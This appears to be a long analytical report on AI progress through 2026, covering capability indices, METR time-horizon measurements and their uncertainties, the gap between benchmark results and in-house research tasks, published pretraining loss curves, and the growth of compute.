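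Another possibility is that Anthropic's models are particularly good at what Anthropic tests. A company that can see its internal benchmarks may improve its models on them, deliberately or not, more than on other tasks. Todd's best guess is that the AECI contains more programming and long, independent tasks than the ECI, which depends more on mathematics at the top of the scale. He cites an outside estimate that converts Mythos Preview's result to about 161 on the public scale, and thinks this may be slightly too high because Anthropic had anchored its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI's later trend line gives about 159.5 for the day of the announcement, with a range of 157 to 164, so on the public scale Mythos Preview took the lead with a score close to the trend.

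The jump could also have been the start of a real acceleration, either because models were learning general skills that carry over to much longer tasks or because AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Todd doubts the second explanation because the productivity gains staff reported from the previous model were too small to produce such a jump. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the advances it could identify to human research, but kept the details secret.

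A larger training run would explain the Opus 4.7 result fairly well, because a smaller model finished at about the same time stayed close to the old trend line, but other explanations remain possible. The best score on the public index rose from 161.7 in late April to 166 in early September, or about 12 points a year, so there was no lasting acceleration across the industry in those months. Anthropic may differ from the industry as a whole, since METR found, using AECI, that the company's pace had roughly doubled.

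## The length of tasks AI can finish, on tests and in real research

Unlike the ECI, METR's measure uses a familiar unit, hours of human work, and its chart of task lengths has become one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, called the time horizon. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

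### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks in software engineering and machine-learning research. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a few seconds. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30. Software scores every answer.

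METR timed skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, as they attempted the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, a type of average that suits quantities that vary by multiples. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no such timings.

Each model then attempted each task about eight times. The models succeeded less often as the tasks got longer, and METR fitted a curve to this decline for each model:

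P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are the two numbers that the fit determines. The function σ is the one the ECI uses, but the difficulty of a task comes from human working time and not from the models' own scores. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. Setting the chance to 80% and solving for t gives:

80% time horizon = h / 4^(1/β)

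The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. A ratio of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With that slope, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour has an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, and it still finishes about 23% of four-hour tasks. A model with a one-hour horizon therefore cannot necessarily do every task that takes a person less than an hour. The horizon also does not measure how long the model works, because METR excludes the model's running time from the calculation.

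The task lengths are also based on how long a competent newcomer would take. When METR timed fixes to its own software in a small side experiment, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the employees who maintained the code, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times better. The same fix could therefore count as a one-hour task if an employee is timed and a ten-hour task if a contractor is.

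### From seven months to under four

Between 2019 and early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate. Doubling every seven months means growing by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, each year.

Later estimates show faster growth in task length. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, enlarged the collection to 228 tasks and reported separate trends for recent years. The latest estimate is in METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, the update's main results are a doubling time of about 3.6 months and a horizon of about one working week for recent models such as GPT-6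 Astra.

| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 method | 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 tasks | since 2023 | 4.3 months | 6.9 times |
| January 2026 tasks | since 2024 | 2.9 months | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | recent models | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The horizon is clearly growing faster than it did before 2024, but the table does not show that growth is still accelerating. In November, METR estimated slower growth than it had in January 2026 for models since 2024, but the two estimates use different tasks and periods, so the difference is not evidence of a slowdown either. A single increase in the growth rate, which Epoch AI's test favoured for reasoning models, would fit all four rows reasonably well.

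The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR changed its collection of tasks in January, the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. Both changes made the trend steeper, and the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although no model had changed. METR attributes this to new tasks that probably differ a little in difficulty from the old ones, and says it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

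METR's curve also assumes that every doubling of task length is an equal step in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption and estimated how difficulty changes with task length from data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and that METR's assumption holds fairly well outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

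This makes the growth between GPT-4, in 2023, and the models of early 2025 less impressive than it looks, because that growth crossed the flat stretch. It cannot explain the pace since then, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached an hour by February 2025 and every leading model after it has been in the range where longer tasks are harder. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth itself, which is not a result of the fitting method, since the fit does not use release dates.

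### When the long tasks run out

The horizon of any one model is much less certain than the trend. The figures below come from METR's January 2026 tasks, and the last column shows the upper bound of each 95% interval divided by the lower bound.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
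| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 3.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12 |

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that are shorter and plenty that are longer. It had few longer ones for Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counts 19 software tasks in the collection that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR calculates its intervals by drawing thousands of random samples from its tasks and refitting the curve to each. If a sample contains almost no tasks that the model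 fails, the fitted curve barely falls, and the 50% point lands far beyond the longest task. This is why the upper limit rose to 66 hours while the lower limit rose much less. In a progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) called the collection nearly saturated.

METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Most errors in human times have little effect on the trend, because overestimating how long a batch of tasks takes people raises every model's horizon. An error confined to the longest tasks matters more, because it affects only the newest models. If those tasks took people half as long as METR estimated, the newest models' horizons would also be about half as long, a difference equal to three or four months of apparent progress at the current pace.

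*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates the effects of several such errors. Counting failed human attempts as well as successful ones raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and true growth would be faster than measured.

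### Forecasts against results

Even Cotra, who had followed this measure closely, struggled to keep up with it. In January 2026, when Opus 4.5 led with a horizon of about five hours, she predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she had added a little in case the recent pace was faster. In February, Opus 4.6 reached about half of her year-end figure. In March, by then at METR, she withdrew the forecast as much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours.

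GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is one working week, or about 40 hours. The January forecast was too low, since the best model reached the top of her range with several months of the year left. But 40 hours is still well short of the 100 hours in the March guess. At one doubling every 3.6 months, Astra's figure from early September would grow to about 85 hours by the end of December. The March guess may still turn out right, but only if growth is somewhat faster than the trend. Kwa and colleagues were further off. In 2025 they extended their own trend and expected a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. At the current pace, the horizon would grow from Astra's 40 hours to 167 hours by the spring of 2027.

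Cotra also doubts that the measure will make sense for much longer. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, but a month of programming divides fairly well into smaller jobs, and a project of several years nearly always does. If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, a model that can reliably do two weeks' work might be able to keep a project of any size moving, with some copies acting as managers and others as workers. She expects this to work only in part, because somebody has to divide up the project, and dividing six months of work well might take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need.

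The length of task that AI can finish also depends on how precisely the task is specified. By March, when the longest measured horizon was 12 hours, AI agents had written a working C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. A compiler has an exact specification and many ready-made tests. So do the tasks in MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR developed with Epoch AI. Models work alone for up to several weeks to rebuild existing programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. The best score in July 2026 was 56%.

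### Tasks that call for judgment

Most research differs from rebuilding an existing program, so METR's November update added more open-ended tasks alongside the longer ones, including some that test judgment. In one, the models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, the models rated philosophical arguments less well than people did.

Press accounts differ on how good the designs were. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff did not consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful. The same article quotes METR as rating newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", where models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Faisal says that no model cleared the bar. The statements are compatible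 if the bar is lower than real usefulness, or if the harsher verdict covers designs that did not include the newest models' work. On either reading, the models improved over the year but were still not much help with this part of METR's job.

The usual explanation for such a gap is that reinforcement learning depends on results that can be checked quickly. A choice of research direction is hard to check because its result may take months and remain open to argument. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to stay hard to establish, since each score needs an expert's time and experts disagree.

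METR's original tests also leave out learning on the job, since every attempt starts afresh. Epoch AI built EBR-bench to look for this ability by having models play a complicated board game, Earthborne Rangers, repeatedly, with the chance to learn from earlier games. As of July 2026, Epoch AI saw little evidence that they got better. A contractor who takes ten times as long as the regular staff in the first week will be much faster after six months, but a model that does not learn from experience will still be a newcomer unless someone writes down everything it needs to know. Models do correct themselves more within a single attempt than they used to. Kwa and colleagues read through failed runs and found that a 2023 version of GPT-4 had got stuck repeating a failed action in 12 of 31 cases, compared with 2 of 32 for o1, an early reasoning model.

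### Success rates inside OpenAI

The best public figures on real research come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026). OpenAI estimated how often its agents finished, without further help, the tasks that staff gave them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

Success depended heavily on the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code. Engineers can check inference code by running and timing it, much as METR's tasks allow, so ease of checking alone can't explain the difference. Inference code has to fit into a large existing system and run extremely fast, and the agents may lack knowledge that the company's engineers haven't written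 down.

These rates are far below what METR's tests suggest. A model with a 40-hour horizon and the usual slope should finish about 90% of three-hour tasks. OpenAI says its models do worse on the work employees give them than on METR's original tasks. Hong's trial of models on Epoch AI's own work also suggests that they do worse on real work than METR's tests would predict.

### Naam's critique of the charts

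Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses this gap to argue against extrapolating from benchmarks in general. Benchmark designers need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, which favours clear-cut problems over the messier ones that make up most jobs. He compares the horizons that benchmarks imply with those that OpenAI and Google observed in their own work, taking Google's from its documentation for the Gemini 4 Argon model. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates for the same models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research, are 111 and 114 times as long. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either the scenario or the METR trend implies.

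He also gives larger ratios, 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, which use an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives internal horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Naam obtained the 26.7 hours by converting ECI scores into time horizons, not from a METR measurement. One objection is that the ECI is a poor basis for this. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon, but Epoch AI warns that other measures need not rise linearly with the ECI. METR's later result suggests that 26.7 hours is too high. If Astra's 50% horizon is about 40 hours and its 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter, the 80% horizon is only 7 to 10 hours, or 33 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The objection therefore rules out the ratio of 133 but not the ratio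 of 33, because a factor of 33 is five doublings, or about 25 ECI points, and no plausible error in the conversion is that large.

Another reply is that some of the tasks employees hand over are impossible. A request may rest on a mistaken idea, need access that the agent does not have, or be too vague for anyone to complete. METR removes such tasks from its tests, and they lower an 80% horizon much more than a 50% one. If 10% of delegated tasks are impossible, a model must succeed at 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which it can do only on much shorter tasks. With the slope from METR's tests, the 80% horizon falls from one-fifth of h to one-eleventh of h. If 15% are impossible, it falls to one twenty-fifth, and at 20% there is no 80% horizon, however good the model.

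Something like this seems to be happening in OpenAI's figures. Its agents finished nearly half of the tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, so their 50% horizon was probably around two hours, about ten times their 80% horizon. On METR's tests the ratio is about five. OpenAI's agents must therefore have failed at many short tasks that we would expect them to finish, given their success on longer ones.

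It may matter even more whose time is measured. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes the task lengths as the time researchers would take, and those researchers know their own systems. METR's contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as people with that knowledge. If the same ratio applied at OpenAI, it would explain a large part of the 33-fold gap, and impossible tasks could explain another factor of two. The gap would still matter to a company deciding what to delegate, because it cares about its own staff's hours, and by that standard the METR chart is far too optimistic.

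The length of tasks AI can finish can grow as fast in real work as on tests, even if it is much shorter in real work. If it stayed at 1/33 of the length on tests, real work would lag by five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. The dates fit this lag well. Eighteen months before September 2026, the leading models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose one-hour horizon on METR's tests implies an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes, the same as OpenAI's internal figure.

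Naam's claim that the gap is widening matters more for the pace of AI progress, but the evidence for it is weaker. It covers four months and rests on the 80% horizon. A constant share of impossible tasks could explain the gap but not its widening, because it would not slow the growth of that horizon. A changing share could slow it, and staff do give agents harder and vaguer work as the agents improve. If the impossible share rose from 10% to 15% in those months, the measured 80% horizon would fall by more than half, enough to hide a doubling in ability.

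The success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks is less sensitive, since the same change would lower it by only two or three percentage points. Given METR's slope, the rise from 23% to 46% corresponds to a horizon about 3.4 times as long after seven months, or one doubling every four months, which is close to the pace on METR's tests. This estimate, too, may overstate the agents' improvement if researchers learned over the summer which jobs to delegate and which to keep. In older work, Kwa and colleagues also found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at about the same rate as on the others. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as novelty and surroundings that change during the task.

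Naam also considers the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Anthropic has not published comparable success rates for its own staff's tasks, so nobody outside the company can check this.

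## How well models predict text, and the claim that pretraining had stalled

Time horizons and benchmark scores describe finished models. Developers can also measure what pretraining alone achieved by testing, before reinforcement learning begins, how well a model predicts text it has not seen. AI companies rarely publish these results, but in November 2026 OpenAI released figures going back to GPT-3.5, and Anthropic followed two weeks later. These figures help test the claim, which spread widely in late 2024, that pretraining had reached its limit.

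### Log-perplexity

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that a model has read "I" and gives the next word, "really", a probability of 5%. It then gives "like" 40% and "chocolate" 2%. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities:

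log-perplexity = −(ln 0.05 + ln 0.40 + ln 0.02) / 3 = (3.00 + 0.92 + 3.91) / 3 = 2.61

Lower is better, and a model that was always certain of the right token would score 0. A model that gave "chocolate" 4% instead of 2% would score 2.38. Raising e to the power of −2.61 converts the original score back into a probability, 7.4%. This is the geometric mean of the three probabilities, or the typical probability that the model gave to the right token.

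OpenAI tests its models on computer code, which is much easier to predict than conversation. Most of its models until late 2025 had a log-perplexity of roughly 0.91, which means they typically gave the actual next token a probability of about 40%. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.76 means about 47%. The difference compounds over a passage, so a model at 0.76 gives ten tokens of actual code about 4.5 times the probability that a model at 0.91 does.

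Predicting text is equivalent to compressing it, because a program that predicts a text well needs to store only what it could not predict. The lower figure therefore means the same code can be stored in about a sixth less space. OpenAI's chief scientist argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that most AI techniques use intelligence that comes from training a very good compressor. He therefore considers progress in compression key to understanding the pace of AI.

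### Why steady investment should look like slowing

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a scaling law to the results. This is a formula that predicts the loss, another name for log-perplexity, from the size of the model and the amount of training text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never completely predictable. For their training text, the researchers estimated E at 1.69, A at 406, B at 411, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

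Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so a developer with ten times as much compute can make both about 3.2 times as large. With the DeepMind values, the formula gives these losses:

| Training compute | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.58 | |
| 10 | 3.2 billion | 63 billion | 2.32 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.13 | 0.18 |
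| 1,000 | 32 billion | 630 billion | 2.00 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.91 | 0.09 |

Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only about 70% as much as the one before. If a company multiplied its compute by ten every two years, its loss would therefore fall more and more slowly, as the formula predicts, but on a chart of loss over time pretraining would seem to be stalling. The formula also doesn't measure usefulness, so the last drop of 0.09 could matter more to users than the first drop of 0.26.

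A shortage of text would slow progress in a different way. If the developer in the last row could not find more than 2 trillion tokens, the term B/D^β would stay at 0.15, and the loss could not fall below 1.84 even with an infinitely large model. But the formula assumes fixed training methods and text quality. Better methods or better-chosen text can lower the loss without more compute, so a real company's loss can fall faster than the table implies.

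### The claim of late 2024

In November 2024 The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some employees had found it was not reliably better at programming, and the report named a shortage of good new text as one cause. Within days, Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start his own company, as saying that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. In a talk that December, Sutskever said the main reason was that computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to train on.

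The evidence came mostly from unnamed employees. Sutskever's view carried weight because he had done as much as anyone to establish that scaling worked. But nobody published loss figures that outsiders could compare with a scaling law, so they could not tell a real limit from the diminishing returns that the law had predicted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that there was no wall.

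OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was the company's largest model yet and cost 30 times as much per input token as GPT-4o, but smaller reasoning models easily beat it at mathematics. Many commentators took this as confirmation that pretraining had stalled. Others thought it was about as good as a much larger model without reasoning training should be, since it had improved slightly at many kinds of task.

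The loss figures now support the second reading. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876, compared with 0.904 for GPT-4o, so the extra scale did improve prediction. It also predicted OpenAI's code better than GPT-5.2 did, though GPT-5.2 came out about ten months later. OpenAI evidently went back to weaker base models for its main products, probably because they cost less to run. The flat stretch in its figures therefore reflects what the company chose to release as well as what it could train.

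### Thirteen base models

OpenAI's figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. The company tested each base model (the model as it stood after pretraining) on a fixed set of its own code that it had held out of training. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. It then began to fall with GPT-5.3 and had dropped to 0.761 by GPT-6.2 Astra. A model that OpenAI had not released by November had a loss of 0.732.

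Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two joined straight lines to the figures for METR, leaving out the unreleased model. On the first line, loss falls by 0.022 a year. On the second, which starts in February 2026, it falls by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. At the later rate, loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate.

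The factor of seven is uncertain. METR puts the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how the analyst fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. A wide range is to be expected because the fit estimates two slopes, a starting level and the date of the break from at most 13 points. The points are also not all independent. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have the same loss, as they would if OpenAI had built both on one base model.

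Even the lowest estimate is a large acceleration. Under the scaling law, steady growth in compute should produce a curve that flattens, so a curve that gets steeper needs further explanation. Raschka would like to see the same figures plotted against training compute, which OpenAI did not publish. That chart would show whether the company only used more compute for pretraining or also got better at it.

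### Whether the break is an artefact

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph comes from how the company took its measurements. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible. It could happen in several ways, which would distort different parts of the graph.

One is a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o, and thezvi is concerned that the figures may not correct for this. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how long the tokens are. Lambert, in *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, warns against comparing scores across vocabularies for this reason. The new tokenizer has about twice as many tokens in its vocabulary and can often cover the same text with fewer of them. If it needed 5% fewer for OpenAI's code, a model that predicted the whole text as well as before would have the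 same total loss spread over fewer tokens, and its score would rise from 0.91 to 0.96.

An uncorrected switch would therefore have hidden some of the improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the true early line would be steeper and the acceleration smaller. But the switch happened in 2024, so it cannot explain a fall that began in 2026. OpenAI could remove the problem by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens, and it could publish that figure without revealing anything more about its models.

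OpenAI also acknowledges that its held-out set is small. This is less of a problem for the trend, because every model predicts the same code and an unusually hard passage raises all the scores together. Leaks are a more serious concern, because the newer models could have partly memorised some held-out files if copies had entered their training data. But to explain the whole fall from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer model would need to have memorised about 16% of the tokens, and there is no evidence of a leak on that scale.

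A stronger objection is that all the test data is code from one company. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that measures prediction separately in 546 domains of text, because a single average hides differences between them. OpenAI's figures cover only one narrow domain. If the company put more code into its training mix in 2026, its models would predict code better, but not necessarily other text. Newer models have also been trained on more recent programming libraries, and probably on more code in the style of AI tools, which by 2026 wrote a large share of AI companies' code. Any of these changes would lower the loss on OpenAI's codebase faster than on text in general.

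Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared training methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. They could not rank their models by loss on a fixed text, because the models had trained on different collections, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks. By that standard, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their models were tiny compared with commercial ones, and they expect careful selection of data to matter less at large scale. Still, the result weakens the simplest version of Sutskever's argument, since developers can get more out of the one internet by choosing better from it. Patel and Han add that gains from better selection can't continue forever with a fixed stock of text, and they did not test whether text written by AI can extend the stock.

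So the measurement problems could plausibly explain part of the measured acceleration, but they do not seem large enough to explain all of it. They also limit how far the result applies beyond code.

### Catching up or speeding up

Even a real fall in the loss need not mean that pretraining has sped up everywhere. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a base model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. After that, the post argues, OpenAI could quickly train larger models on chips it already had. gw is not certain of this explanation but considers it the leading one.

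If gw is right, the rate since February overstates the underlying pace because delayed progress arrived within a few months, and a longer interval is a better guide. Between GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the loss fell by 0.143, or 0.057 a year, a little over a third of the recent rate. gw's explanation also implies that the pace should drop once OpenAI has caught up, but the unreleased model's score shows no sign of this yet. At 0.732, it is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra by about two months of progress at the recent rate.

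Anthropic's figures offer a partial check, since a delay at OpenAI should not affect them. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published them in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, presents them as a response in kind to Pachocki's. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the values from his charts:

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss |
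|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Best internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

These values are far lower than OpenAI's, but this does not mean that Claude predicts better, because each company tests on its own code. Outsiders can therefore learn only from the slopes, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains. Comparing slopes between companies also needs care, because a fall of 0.01 may be harder to achieve on one company's test than on the other's. It is safest to compare each company's recent pace with its own earlier pace.

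From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to the best internal model, it fell by 0.025 in seven months, or about 0.043 a year, roughly double the earlier pace. This comparison tends to overstate the speedup, because Mythos Preview had already gone through the delay between training and release, while the internal model is unreleased. According to Techkoll, METR also finds that Anthropic's loss has fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. It attributes part of the difference to OpenAI's loss being flat before 2026, while Anthropic's was still falling.

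This supports much of gw's explanation. The acceleration was modest at a company whose base models had kept improving and dramatic at one whose base models had not. The strong version of the 2024 claim, that pretraining had reached a general limit, was wrong, since Anthropic's loss was lower in April 2026 than in early 2025, and lower again by November. The weaker version, that OpenAI was getting very little out of pretraining at the time, was accurate.

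### What the loss leaves out

Lorica's comparison of GPT-4o and o3 showed that OpenAI's models kept improving, largely through reinforcement learning, while their loss did not change. The table below adds three models and uses capability scores from AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI.

| OpenAI model | Loss | AECI | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 40.5% |
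| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 40.5% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 40.6% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 41.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 | 46.7% |

Judged by loss, GPT-4.5 is better than o3, but it scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have practically identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

The recent fall in loss has not brought a matching jump in capability either. In the 11 months between GPT-4o and o3, AECI scores rose at 24 points a year. In the 19 months between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, they rose at about 17 points a year, even though the loss fell by 0.141. This comparison is rough because it uses only two pairs of models, and o3 was an unusually large step. But Techkoll reports that METR found no break in the public ECI or its own capability index in early 2026.

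Three METR researchers have suggested a reason, in a research note that went through less review than METR's reports. A model's ability depends partly on how well it predicts the next token, and partly on how effectively it uses many tokens in a row, for instance to work through a problem before answering. They suggest that OpenAI's models improved mainly through better use of many tokens in 2024 and 2025, and that much more of the improvement came from better prediction in 2026. If so, overall ability could have risen at a steady pace even though the main source of improvement changed. This explanation fits the figures, but it is still a hypothesis. So is the simpler possibility that better prediction of OpenAI's code adds less to general ability than Pachocki believes.

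Pachocki also proposed that companies use the loss to set common limits, and that no company cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan agrees that the loss is an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be, but he objects to a limit that ignores reinforcement learning. Such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3. He also expects companies would respond by applying more reinforcement learning to smaller base models, which he considers riskier.

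His remaining objection, as 凤凰网 summarises it, is that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers never see the loss. It could, for example, change the last phase of pretraining or format the test text in an unfamiliar way. To make a model look worse on a broad set of benchmarks, it would have to sell a weaker product or lie about the results. OpenAI and Anthropic trained the models in their published figures before any such limit existed, so they had no reason of this kind to distort the figures. Later figures would be harder to trust if a limit came into force.

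## What paid for the gains, and whether it can be repeated

Developers can lower a model's loss or raise its scores by training it with more computing power, finding methods that need less of it, or letting the finished model work longer on each answer. All three require money and chips, so how long the recent pace of progress can last depends on how much each contributed and what further gains from each would require.

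In a simple account of training, effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A standard estimate from 2024 is that better methods make each unit of compute go about 2.8 times as far every year. Effective compute would then grow about 14-fold a year (5 × 2.8). Because the two factors multiply, their shares of the growth come from logarithms, with compute accounting for 61% (ln 5 / ln 14) and methods for 39%. If training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year and methods kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would grow sevenfold a year, and each tenfold increase would take about 14 months instead of a little over 10.

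That is a real slowdown, but not a halt. The account is too simple, though, because it leaves out the computing power that models use after training and treats better methods as independent of computing power, which recent work disputes.

### More chips, and a larger share of them

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, tracks the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. This total has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees hints of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. As of July, Nvidia had not booked any sales of its next generation, Rubin.

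Quarterly sales add to the stock of running chips that developers can use. Epoch AI estimated that this stock had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. The latest figure, for the year to mid-2026, is 2.6 times. The drop is mostly a delayed effect of the earlier slowdown in sales growth. When yearly additions grow at a steady rate, the stock ends up growing at the same rate, so after the surge of 2023 its growth was bound to fall towards 2.5 times a year.

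In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Epoch AI's Jason Li calculates that capacity for running AI agents grew much faster, by a factor of 4.6 in the same year. An agent's model writes one token at a time, and the chip has to reread the model's parameters from memory for each token, so a chip with fast arithmetic but slow memory spends much of its time waiting. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, therefore counts memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic, and newer chips have improved more on those. Despite this growth in capacity, Sevilla (2026) estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply.

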